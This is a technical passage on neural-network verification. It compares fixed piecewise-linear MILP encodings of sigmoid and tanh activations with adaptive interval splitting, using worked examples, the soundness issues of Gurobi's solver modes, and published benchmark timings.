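According to Hübner and colleagues' summary of *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (Sasao, Frenzen and Butler, 2010), the number of breakpoints needed for a function with three continuous derivatives approaches c/√e as the error e shrinks, where c is a constant. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes about ten times as many pieces.

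For tanh, the integral over the real line is finite, about 3.39, because the tails flatten quickly. The formula then gives about 12 pieces for an error of 0.01, 38 for 0.001 and 120 for 0.0001. For the sigmoid, the integral is 2.40 and the counts are 9, 27 and 85. The counts differ only because the sigmoid is half as tall as tanh. An error of 0.005 on the sigmoid corresponds to 0.01 on tanh and also takes 12 pieces.

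The formula is an approximation for small errors, but it is already close at an error of 0.01, where 11 pieces cover tanh on [−4, 4] if each is as long as the error allows. It is less reliable with very few pieces. For tanh on [−4, 4] with five pieces, it predicts an error of 0.05, while the best placement achieves 0.042. Schwartz and colleagues remark that up to five pieces approximate sigmoid and tanh well, but whether an error of this size is acceptable depends on how much the later layers amplify it.

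Letting the approximation leave the curve at its breakpoints halves the error of each piece, so the same accuracy takes about 30% fewer pieces. Poor placement has a larger effect:

- *Equal widths.* Every piece must be narrow enough for the most curved part of tanh, so an error of 0.01 takes 25 pieces on [−4, 4] and 125 on [−20, 20]. With the best placement, the count stays near 12 however wide the interval is.
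- *Flat steps.* A step can cover a rise of only 2e. Since tanh rises by 2 in total, a staircase like Pulina and Tacchella's needs at least 100 steps for an error of 0.01 and 10,000 for 0.0001.
- *Repeated halving.* Sundar, Sanjeevi and Nagarajan (2020), in *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions*, enclose each piece in a triangle formed by its secant and the tangents at its two ends. The height of the triangle is at most (b − a)|f′(a) − f′(b)|/4, and they always halve the piece for which this limit is largest. On [−4, 4], starting with a breakpoint at zero, their rule needs 18 pieces to bring every height below 0.02, the height of a band with error 0.01.

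The formula applies only to functions of one variable. For functions of two variables, such as the products in the car's equations of motion, nobody has a general exact method for finding the smallest number of pieces. *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026) gives the first lower bounds on this number for 45 standard test cases. In 16 of them, the bound equals the number of pieces in the best known solution, so that number is the minimum.

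### A network of 600 neurons

Twelve pieces are manageable for one neuron, but every neuron needs its own set. The table gives the totals for a network with six layers of 100 tanh neurons, all with wide pre-activation intervals.

| Largest error per neuron | Pieces per neuron | Binaries, incremental | Binaries, logarithmic | Weights, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 6,600 | 2,400 | 7,800 |
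| 0.001 | 38 | 22,200 | 3,600 | 23,400 |
| 0.0001 | 120 | 71,400 | 4,200 | 72,600 |

A ReLU network of the same size needs at most 600 binaries. The totals in the table are a worst case, though. A tanh neuron confined to [−0.2, 0.2] stays within about 0.001 of a single straight line, so it needs no binaries at the first two accuracy levels. But the table gives the errors at each neuron, which can grow on the way to the output.

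### One claim, proved both ways

A network with one input and two tanh neurons shows how the two approaches use their pieces. Its output is

g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), with x in [−2, 2],

and the claim is that g never exceeds 0.35. The true maximum is 0.3003, near x = 0.531.

Both methods enclose each neuron's curve in its convex hull on each piece. The upper bound on g is the largest gap between the top of the first hull and the bottom of the second. Splitting the range of x splits both neurons' intervals, because their pre-activations are 2x and x.

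Without any split, the bound is 0.684. An adaptive verifier that always halves the interval it has not yet settled proceeds as follows:

1. It splits at 0. The left half has a bound of 0.267 and is finished. The right half has 0.549.
2. It splits [0, 2] at 1. The bound on [1, 2] is 0.202, and the bound on [0, 1] is 0.382.
3. It splits [0, 1] at 0.5. The two parts have bounds of 0.301 and 0.312.

Three splits therefore prove the claim, with four intervals of widths 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

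A fixed partition into four equal pieces fails because one piece is [0, 1], where the bound is 0.382. Five equal pieces happen to succeed, with a bound of 0.341, and eight give 0.312. But the position of the pieces matters more than their number. Four fixed pieces with breakpoints at 0, 0.5 and 1 reproduce the adaptive proof exactly. Three are enough if the breakpoints are at 0 and 0.6, which give bounds of 0.267, 0.315 and 0.324.

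It is hard to know where to put the pieces. If the location of g's maximum is unknown, a verifier has to limit the error everywhere to guarantee its result. With an error band of e, each neuron can add at most 2e to the bound, so the total excess is at most 4e. The margin between 0.3003 and 0.35 then allows e = 0.0124, which by the formula takes about 11 pieces for the first neuron and nine for the second. In the incremental form, that means 18 binaries instead of the four that the three-piece partition needs. Choosing e this way also requires knowing the margin, which is usually what the verification is meant to determine.

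The convex hull of a smooth curve has curved edges, which a linear solver must replace with straight ones. With Sundar and colleagues' triangles, the bound on [−2, 0] rises from 0.267 to 0.443, and the adaptive verifier needs a fourth split, at −1. The largest bound among the resulting five intervals is 0.345.

### Tighter claims

The gap between the methods widens as the claim approaches the true maximum. The table gives the number of intervals that adaptive halving needs, again with convex hulls. For equal pieces, it gives the first number in the sequence 4, 8, 16, … that is enough to prove the claim.

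| Claim | Intervals, adaptive halving | Equal fixed pieces |
|---|---|---|
| g ≤ 0.35 | 4 | 8 |
| g ≤ 0.31 | 5 | 16 |
| g ≤ 0.301 | 7 | 64 |
| g ≤ 0.3004 | 9 | 128 |

Adaptive halving needs so few intervals because only those near the maximum, at x = 0.531, have to be narrow. At a distance d from the maximum, g is lower by about 0.83d², so a bound there can be loose by that amount without spoiling the proof. The hull's error grows with the square of the interval's width, so the permitted width is roughly proportional to d. Each halving of the distance to the maximum therefore adds only a constant number of intervals.

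This depends on the bound improving with the square of the width. Interval arithmetic bounds improve only in proportion to the width, so adaptive halving needs 17 intervals instead of four to prove g ≤ 0.35. For tighter claims, the number grows roughly as one over the square root of the margin. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls this repeated branching near the optimum the cluster effect, and cites analyses showing that overcoming it requires at least second-order bounds. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) reports that, in general, the work is polynomial in 1/ε with first-order bounds and typically a constant times log(1/ε) with second-order bounds, where ε is the permitted error in the optimum.

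The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed partition, because a MILP solver does not have to visit all 128 pieces. The partition's breakpoints include every split point of the nine-interval proof, so the solver could make the same splits. But its initial model has 127 binaries per neuron in the incremental form, and most of them describe parts of the curve that never affect the proof.

### The error that remains

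With eight equal pieces, the final bound on g is 0.312, so this partition cannot prove g ≤ 0.31. The solver would return x = 0.605, where the piecewise-linear model permits an output of 0.312 and the network produces 0.296. More time or a faster solver would not lower the bound, because 0.312 is already the model's exact maximum.

Duguet and colleagues give a simple bound on this lasting error. If only the objective is nonlinear and its piecewise-linear approximation stays within δ of it, the optimal value changes by at most δ. A network with one hidden layer has this form because its output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activation functions. In deeper networks, errors also pass through later activation functions, so δ has to come from a layer-by-layer bound or from the MILP itself.

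The lasting error shrinks quickly at first as the number of pieces grows. Hübner and colleagues measured the effect on optimisation problems with 100 curved cost functions, evaluating each approximate solution on the original functions. Doubling the number of equal pieces from 10 to 20 improved the original objective by a median of 26%, while doubling from 50 to 100 improved it by 1.3% and from 5,000 to 10,000 by 0.0003%. These figures measure solution quality rather than the proven bounds that verification requires, but they suggest that very fine partitions are rarely worth their size.

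According to Hübner and colleagues, spatial branch-and-bound, which splits intervals adaptively, reaches any tolerance above zero in finitely many steps if repeated splitting shrinks the boxes to points and the gap between the bound and the function vanishes as they shrink. With a tolerance of zero, it generally converges only in the limit. If a piecewise-linear approximation replaces the activation function, branching at the breakpoints finishes even with zero tolerance, but the result is exact only for the approximation, not for the original network.

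In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GenBaB verifies more images when it has more time, while the version without splitting verifies some easy images quickly and cannot use the rest of its time limit.

A MILP-based verifier can remove the error floor of a fixed partition by refining the partition between solves. *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (Montez, Sanjeevi and Sundar, 2025) does this for sines and cosines.

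### When many neurons need splitting together

In the example with one input, each split narrowed the ranges of both neurons, and most intervals were settled early. The number of subproblems can grow much faster when many neurons contribute to the looseness of the bounds and no single split tightens them all.

The toy network's output, σ(t) + σ(−t), always equals 1, so the outputs of k separate copies always add up to k. Suppose a verifier has to prove that this total never exceeds k + 0.15. An unsplit copy has an upper bound of about 1.20, and splitting cannot bring any other copy's bound below 1, so a subproblem with even one unsplit copy has a bound of at least about k + 0.20. The verifier can therefore discard a subproblem only after splitting every copy at least once, which puts it at least k splits deep in the search tree. If each split creates two branches, the verifier must discard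 at least 2ᵏ subproblems, which is 1,024 for ten copies and more than a billion for 30.

The MILP stays small. With convex hulls on eight equal pieces per neuron, the final bound is at most 1.012 for each copy and 10.12 for ten copies, so eight pieces are enough. In the incremental form, the 20 neurons need 140 binaries. For 30 copies, 14 pieces per neuron are enough, and the model has 780 binaries.

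However, a small model can still require a long search. Because the formulation is sharp, its relaxation also starts at about 1.20 per copy, and branching on a binary variable divides the interval just as a split does. By the same argument, a solver that relies on branching alone needs a tree with at least 2ᵏ leaves. To do better, it needs other tools, such as cutting planes that tighten several subproblems at once, or preprocessing that recognises the copies as independent and solves them one at a time. A splitting verifier could also separate the copies. In an ordinary network, separating the problem is harder for both methods because the neurons share their inputs.

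Exponential growth of this kind is common in branch-and-bound. *Global optimization for low-dimensional switching linear regression and bounded-error estimation* (2017) describes an algorithm that fits several linear models to one set of data, and its worst-case running time is exponential in the total number of coefficients. Adding another model increases the number of splits needed and loosens each lower bound. Adding neurons to a network can have both effects too.

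How fast the tree grows in practice depends strongly on the bounds. Hübner and colleagues compared their own spatial branch-and-bound solver with Gurobi's global solver, which also uses spatial branch-and-bound, on problems that minimise a sum of curved functions, with one variable per function and one linear constraint linking the variables. Gurobi broke each function into elementary operations and bounded those separately. Hübner and colleagues' solver replaced each function with 10,000 fixed linear pieces and used the convex hull of the result.

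| Variables | Gurobi's global solver, median time | Hulls of fixed pieces, median time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 s | 9 s |
| 12 | 56 s | 12 s |
| 14 | 580 s | 15 s |
| 20 | reached the limit of 1,800 s | 23 s |

Gurobi's time grew roughly exponentially with the number of variables, while the hull-based solver's grew roughly linearly. With ten variables, the median lower bound before any split was −3,586 for Gurobi and −92 for the hull-based solver. The hull-based solver accepts a small lasting error that Gurobi does not, but that hardly explains the difference. Both solvers split continuous ranges during the search, but the hull-based solver had tighter bounds and needed far less time. It also combines fixed pieces with adaptive splitting. The linear program at each node contains only the edges of the current hulls, without a variable for every piece.

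### Which problems suit which method

A fixed partition works best when a coarse one is enough, as when the claim holds by a wide margin, the pre-activation intervals are narrow, or few neurons have curved activation functions. The verifier can use the formula to check in advance whether the model will be a manageable size. A MILP also has an advantage if the problem contains other yes-or-no choices, such as ReLU units or switches in a controlled system, because the solver can handle them all together. Queries about the same input region can share the partition.

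Adaptive splitting works best when the difficulty is concentrated in a small region, as it was near x = 0.531. A claim with a small margin then needs only a few more splits, while a fixed partition must be fine everywhere or happen to be fine in that region. Splitting also suits wide intervals, because neurons that do not affect the bound can keep their two lines. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons, and each split then narrows many pre-activation intervals.

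Loose initial bounds on many neurons make verification hard for both methods. The sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, on which GenBaB's splits verified no additional images, may be an example. A fixed partition for this network would need 9,900 binary variables in the incremental form for an error of 0.005 per neuron, and its search would also start from a loose relaxation. Tighter pre-activation intervals would help both methods by reducing the number of pieces and splits needed.

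## What measured running times show

The number of pieces or splits does not determine running time, because one search step can take microseconds in a small model and seconds in a large one. A fair timing test would run both methods on the same problem with the same software. Gurobi, a commercial solver, comes closest to allowing this because it can either replace a sigmoid with fixed pieces or split the sigmoid's input interval during the search.

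### Gurobi's two modes

According to Gurobi (2024), versions 9 and 10 of the solver replaced nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear approximations during presolve, the simplification step before the search. Version 11 added the FuncNonlinear parameter. Gurobi keeps the fixed approximation when the parameter is 0. When it is 1, Gurobi encloses each curve in a linear relaxation, splits the curve's input interval during the search, and tightens the relaxation on each side of the split. The *Nonlinear Constraints* chapter of Gurobi's version 13 manual describes this as spatial branch-and-bound.

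According to the manual for version 11, Gurobi's *FuncNonlinear* parameter defaults to 0, the fixed approximation. Version 12 changed the default to 1, which selects splitting. Version 13 deprecated the constraints that offer this choice, although their fixed mode still works. The constraints that replace them always use splitting. They support tanh directly, whereas the older ones support only the sigmoid, so a user who wants fixed pieces for a tanh network has to write tanh(z) as 2σ(2z) − 1. The manual for version 13 recommends splitting in most cases, especially when accuracy matters, but says fixed pieces may be faster when it does not.

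In fixed mode, the FuncPieces parameter controls the partition. A value of 2 or more sets the number of pieces, all equally wide. A value of 1 sets their width instead, −1 limits the absolute error, and −2 limits the relative error. The error limit is 0.001 by default and can be set as low as 10⁻⁶, according to Gurobi's *FuncPieceError*. By default, Gurobi controls the relative error, according to its *Parameter Reference*. Presolve often narrows the input intervals before Gurobi places the pieces, which reduces the number needed. The pieces then stay the same for the whole search.

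### Why the fixed mode is unsound by default

By default, Gurobi puts the breakpoints on the curve and sets the neuron's output equal to the piecewise-linear function, with no error band or separate upper and lower bounds. The model therefore approximates the network without enclosing it, so its maximum can be lower than the network's.

The network g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. With four equal pieces per neuron, both approximations are exact at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and linear in between. The model's maximum is therefore the largest value of g at those points, g(1) = 0.202. A verifier that used this value as a bound would report that g never exceeds 0.25, although g reaches 0.3003. Adding each neuron's largest error to 0.202 gives a sound but very loose bound of 0.57.

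The manual describes a similar failure with the constraints y = 2x − 1 and y = x². The point (1, 1) satisfies both. If the approximation of x² has breakpoints at 0.9 and 1.1, its value at x = 1 is 1.01, and Gurobi reports that the problem is infeasible. A verifier that searches for violations takes "infeasible" as "proved", so the same error would produce a false proof.

A verifier can correct this by adding an error variable to each neuron, as Schwartz and colleagues do. It can also model each sigmoid twice, once from above with Gurobi's FuncPieceRatio parameter set to 1 and once from below with it set to 0, and let the neuron's output lie anywhere between the two. Gurobi guarantees that these approximations stay on the correct side of the curve for every supported function except polynomials of degree above five. Modeling each sigmoid twice roughly doubles the number of pieces, so timings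 of the default mode understate the time a sound verifier would need.

The splitting mode does not have this problem, because its relaxations contain every true point of the curve. But Gurobi still accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and later operations can magnify the violation. In Gurobi's example, an error of that size in an intermediate variable changes the final result from 99.9 to 100.0. A verifier should therefore run any counterexample through the real network before reporting it.

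### The student-admission example

Gurobi demonstrated both modes on a university admissions problem. A logistic regression predicts the probability that a student will enrol, given a test score, a grade score and the size of the scholarship offered. The solver divides a scholarship budget among 100 students to maximise the expected number who enrol. The model has one sigmoid per student and one budget constraint. The runs used a test release of version 11 on a laptop.

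| Treatment of the sigmoids | Variables after presolve | Subproblems searched | Time | Largest reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pieces, default settings | 1,326 | 5 | 0.10 s | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Splitting | 153 | 573 | 0.14 s | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed pieces, tighter error limit | 1,516,093 | 23 | 705 s | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the default accuracy, the two modes took almost the same time, although splitting searched more than a hundred times as many subproblems, each of them small. To reach similar accuracy with fixed pieces, Gurobi needed about 5,000 times as long. It spent 658 of the 705 seconds in presolve, before the search began.

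The first run also illustrates the unsoundness. Its upper bound on expected enrolments was 57.527, but the splitting run found a division of the budget that achieves 57.534. The difference is tiny, but a verifier relying on that bound would have accepted a false claim as proved.

Accurate fixed pieces probably require less time than the measured 705 seconds. By the formula from the previous section, about 850 pieces are enough to approximate the whole sigmoid with an absolute error of 10⁻⁶, but the slow run had about 20,000 variables per remaining curve. If it kept Gurobi's default limit on relative error, Gurobi had to place many narrow pieces far out in the lower tail, where the sigmoid is almost zero and even a tiny absolute error can be large relative to its value. A limit on absolute error would have avoided most of those pieces. The two accurate runs also stopped at different gaps between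 the best solution and the bound, 0.009% for splitting and zero for the slow run.

Gurobi's package for embedding machine-learning models in optimisation problems now uses splitting by default for the sigmoid. That is reasonable for problems like this one, but a single problem with one layer of sigmoids is weak evidence about deep networks.

### The same pieces with and without binary variables

Hübner and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on many more problems. Both methods optimised the same piecewise-linear functions, so neither could gain speed by accepting a larger error. One method encoded the pieces in a MILP, using one of four logarithmic formulations, and solved it with Gurobi. The other used no binary variables. It kept the convex hull of each function over its current interval, found the function whose hull was loosest at the current solution, and split that function's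 interval at that point.

The first group of problems involves shipping goods between ten locations at minimum cost, with a concave cost curve for each pair of locations. The second involves dividing a fixed total among 100 variables, each with its own curve. Those curves approximate smooth functions, many with several bends. Hübner and colleagues generated 50 random problems for each number of pieces and allowed 30 minutes per problem. The table gives median times in seconds, and each row includes the time for the fastest of the four MILP formulations.

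| Pieces per curve | Shipping, MILP | Shipping, splitting | Dividing a total, MILP | Dividing a total, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 4.55 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 4.11 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 45.7 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 330 | 7.2 | 71.8 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 8 | 208 | 111 |

With 10,000 pieces, splitting was about 90 times as fast on the shipping problems but less than twice as fast on the others. The medians for 1,000 pieces slightly overstate splitting's performance on the other problems, where one of the MILP formulations was the fastest method on 37 of the 50.

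The splitting method's large advantage on the shipping problems depends partly on the shape of the cost curves. When a solver minimises a concave cost, the lower edge of the function's convex hull is a single straight line between the ends of the interval, however many pieces the function has. Extra pieces therefore add almost nothing to the linear programs that the splitting method solves, while the MILP needs a variable for each breakpoint.

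A verifier rarely needs thousands of pieces per neuron; the counts for tanh in the previous section ran from 12 to 120. In that range, the MILPs were faster on both groups of problems. They were about 17 times as fast with ten pieces on the shipping problems, and about twice as fast with 100 pieces on either group. But Hübner and colleagues compared a Python prototype with a mature commercial solver, and the prototype spent up to half its time passing data to and from Gurobi. A better implementation could plausibly remove the twofold difference, though probably not the 17-fold one.

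The objective in these problems is a sum of functions of one variable, so they resemble a network with one hidden layer and cannot show how splits and approximation errors in early layers affect the bounds on later ones. The variables are also much freer than neurons, because a single constraint links the 100 variables in the second group, whereas a network's inputs determine every pre-activation.

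In the previous section's experiment, Gurobi's own splitting mode was far slower than the prototype. That result should not carry over directly to sigmoid networks, because Gurobi had to break up complicated functions in that experiment, whereas the sigmoid is already one of its basic functions.

### 773 problems at five levels of accuracy

Braun and Burlacu tested fixed pieces on a much broader set of 773 problems from MINLPLib, a public library of nonlinear optimisation problems. They rewrote every formula in terms of functions of one variable, much as OVERT does with equations of motion, and enclosed each function in an error band. They solved the resulting MILPs with Gurobi, allowing four hours per problem. They tested eight encodings and five limits on the error of each function.

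The table gives results for the incremental and logarithmic forms from the section on encodings. The last column shows how far the MILP's optimum typically was from the true optimum on the problems Braun and Burlacu could compare.

| Error limit per function | Median pieces per function | Solved, incremental | Solved, logarithmic | Median gap to true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 589 | 577 | 61% |
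| 1 | 2 | 516 | 475 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 356 | 319 | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | 53 | 259 | 257 | 0.01% |
| 0.000001 | 521 | 175 | 183 | 0.00% |

The incremental form therefore solved more problems than the logarithmic form until the partitions became very fine, even though it uses many more binary variables. Its branches tighten the relaxation better, which apparently outweighs the larger model size when there are few pieces. The incremental form is probably the better first choice for a verifier with about a dozen pieces per neuron. Most of the direct comparisons by Hübner and colleagues omit the incremental form because their early tests showed that encodings with one binary variable per piece were not competitive at 50 pieces or more.

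With the incremental form, tightening the error limit from 1 to 0.000001 reduced the number of solved problems by two thirds. At the tightest limit, only 50 of the unsolved problems ran out of time. The other 548 produced no result, which Braun and Burlacu attribute to models that took too long to build or did not fit in memory.

They conclude that piecewise-linear relaxations can be a reasonable alternative to spatial branch-and-bound. They did not run a spatial branch-and-bound solver on the same problems, so their evidence is the small gap in the last column. It shows that fixed pieces can give accurate bounds on the problems solved, but not that they do so faster than splitting. The median gaps at the tighter limits also cover only the problems that remained solvable, which were probably the easier ones.

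These problems are closer to neural networks than those of Hübner and colleagues in that many of them contain nested functions, so an error in one function passes through others. But half of the problems have 24 or fewer nonlinear functions, while a network with six layers of 100 neurons has 600. The error limits are not directly comparable either, because the functions in the library have very different scales. An error of 1 may be small for a cost in the thousands, but it covers the entire range of tanh.

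### Do extra pieces slow the solver?

Sidrane and colleagues saw little immediate effect when they added pieces to the bounds in OVERT. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-line bounds for sigmoid networks appeared in the first section, say that using several segments per activation function would drastically reduce scalability. Both claims can be right because they concern very different numbers of curves.

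An OVERT model that spans ten time steps of the pendulum, with a controller of two 25-neuron layers, contains ten sines, one per step, and 500 neurons. In OVERT's encoding, adding one piece to a curve's upper bound and one to its lower bound takes four more binary variables. Refining all ten sines this way adds 40 binary variables to a model that already needs up to 500 for its ReLU units. If the controller used tanh, refining its neurons in the same way would add 2,000.

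In measurements by Hübner and colleagues, going from 10 to 100 pieces on every curve increased the fastest MILP's median time sevenfold on the shipping problems and about twelvefold on the others. The logarithmic encodings added only about three binary variables per curve, so much of the slowdown probably came from larger linear programs. Extra pieces can therefore increase running time even when they add few binary variables, which agrees with what Akinwande and colleagues found for OvertPoly.

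For networks, the best evidence is Wu and colleagues' experiment on image generators, in which starting with two or three pieces per sigmoid usually gave worse results than two fixed lines. Schwartz and colleagues' timeouts on their largest network are consistent with this result, although that network has an unusually large number of curves. Zhang and colleagues' warning is therefore well supported for large networks.

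Extra pieces still add little time to some proofs. If the root relaxation or a few branches are enough to prove the claim, the solver never has to determine which piece most neurons are on.

### No direct test on sigmoid or tanh networks

No published experiment appears to compare a fixed-partition MILP with an interval-splitting verifier on the same sigmoid or tanh networks. Wu and colleagues come close, but they compare fixed pieces with the refinement of one shared model, not with interval splitting.

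Comparing running times across papers is unreliable for several reasons, including differences in hardware. GenBaB runs on a GPU, while MILP solvers mostly solve linear programs on CPUs. The GPU routine of Zhou and colleagues was almost 900 times as fast as Gurobi on small linear programs, and a difference that large could hide any effect of how the two methods choose their splits.

The tools also solve different problems. GenBaB checks whether a label can change, and can discard a subproblem as soon as its bound is good enough. Schwartz and colleagues compute the full range of each output, so their solver has to keep improving the bound until it is close to the optimum. Time limits range from 300 seconds per image for GenBaB to 12 hours per problem for OVERT.

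The quality of the starting bounds can matter more than the search. For example, α,β-CROWN without splitting outperformed VeriNet on tanh networks. A MILP that starts from interval arithmetic would be at a similar disadvantage against a verifier that starts from tuned linear bounds, even if both could use the same pieces.

Running time can also depend heavily on the network being verified. Retraining the TORA controller made OvertPoly hundreds of times as fast, so when two methods are tested on different networks of the same size, a difference in speed may be due to the networks.

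Comparing the two modes that Gurobi offers in versions 11 to 13 would remove most of these differences. A tester could build one sigmoid network, give both modes the same proven pre-activation intervals, correct the fixed mode so that its pieces enclose the curves, and time both on the same claims. This would show whether splitting during the search is faster than fixing the pieces in advance when both methods solve linear programs on the same processor. It would not predict GenBaB's running time on a graphics card.
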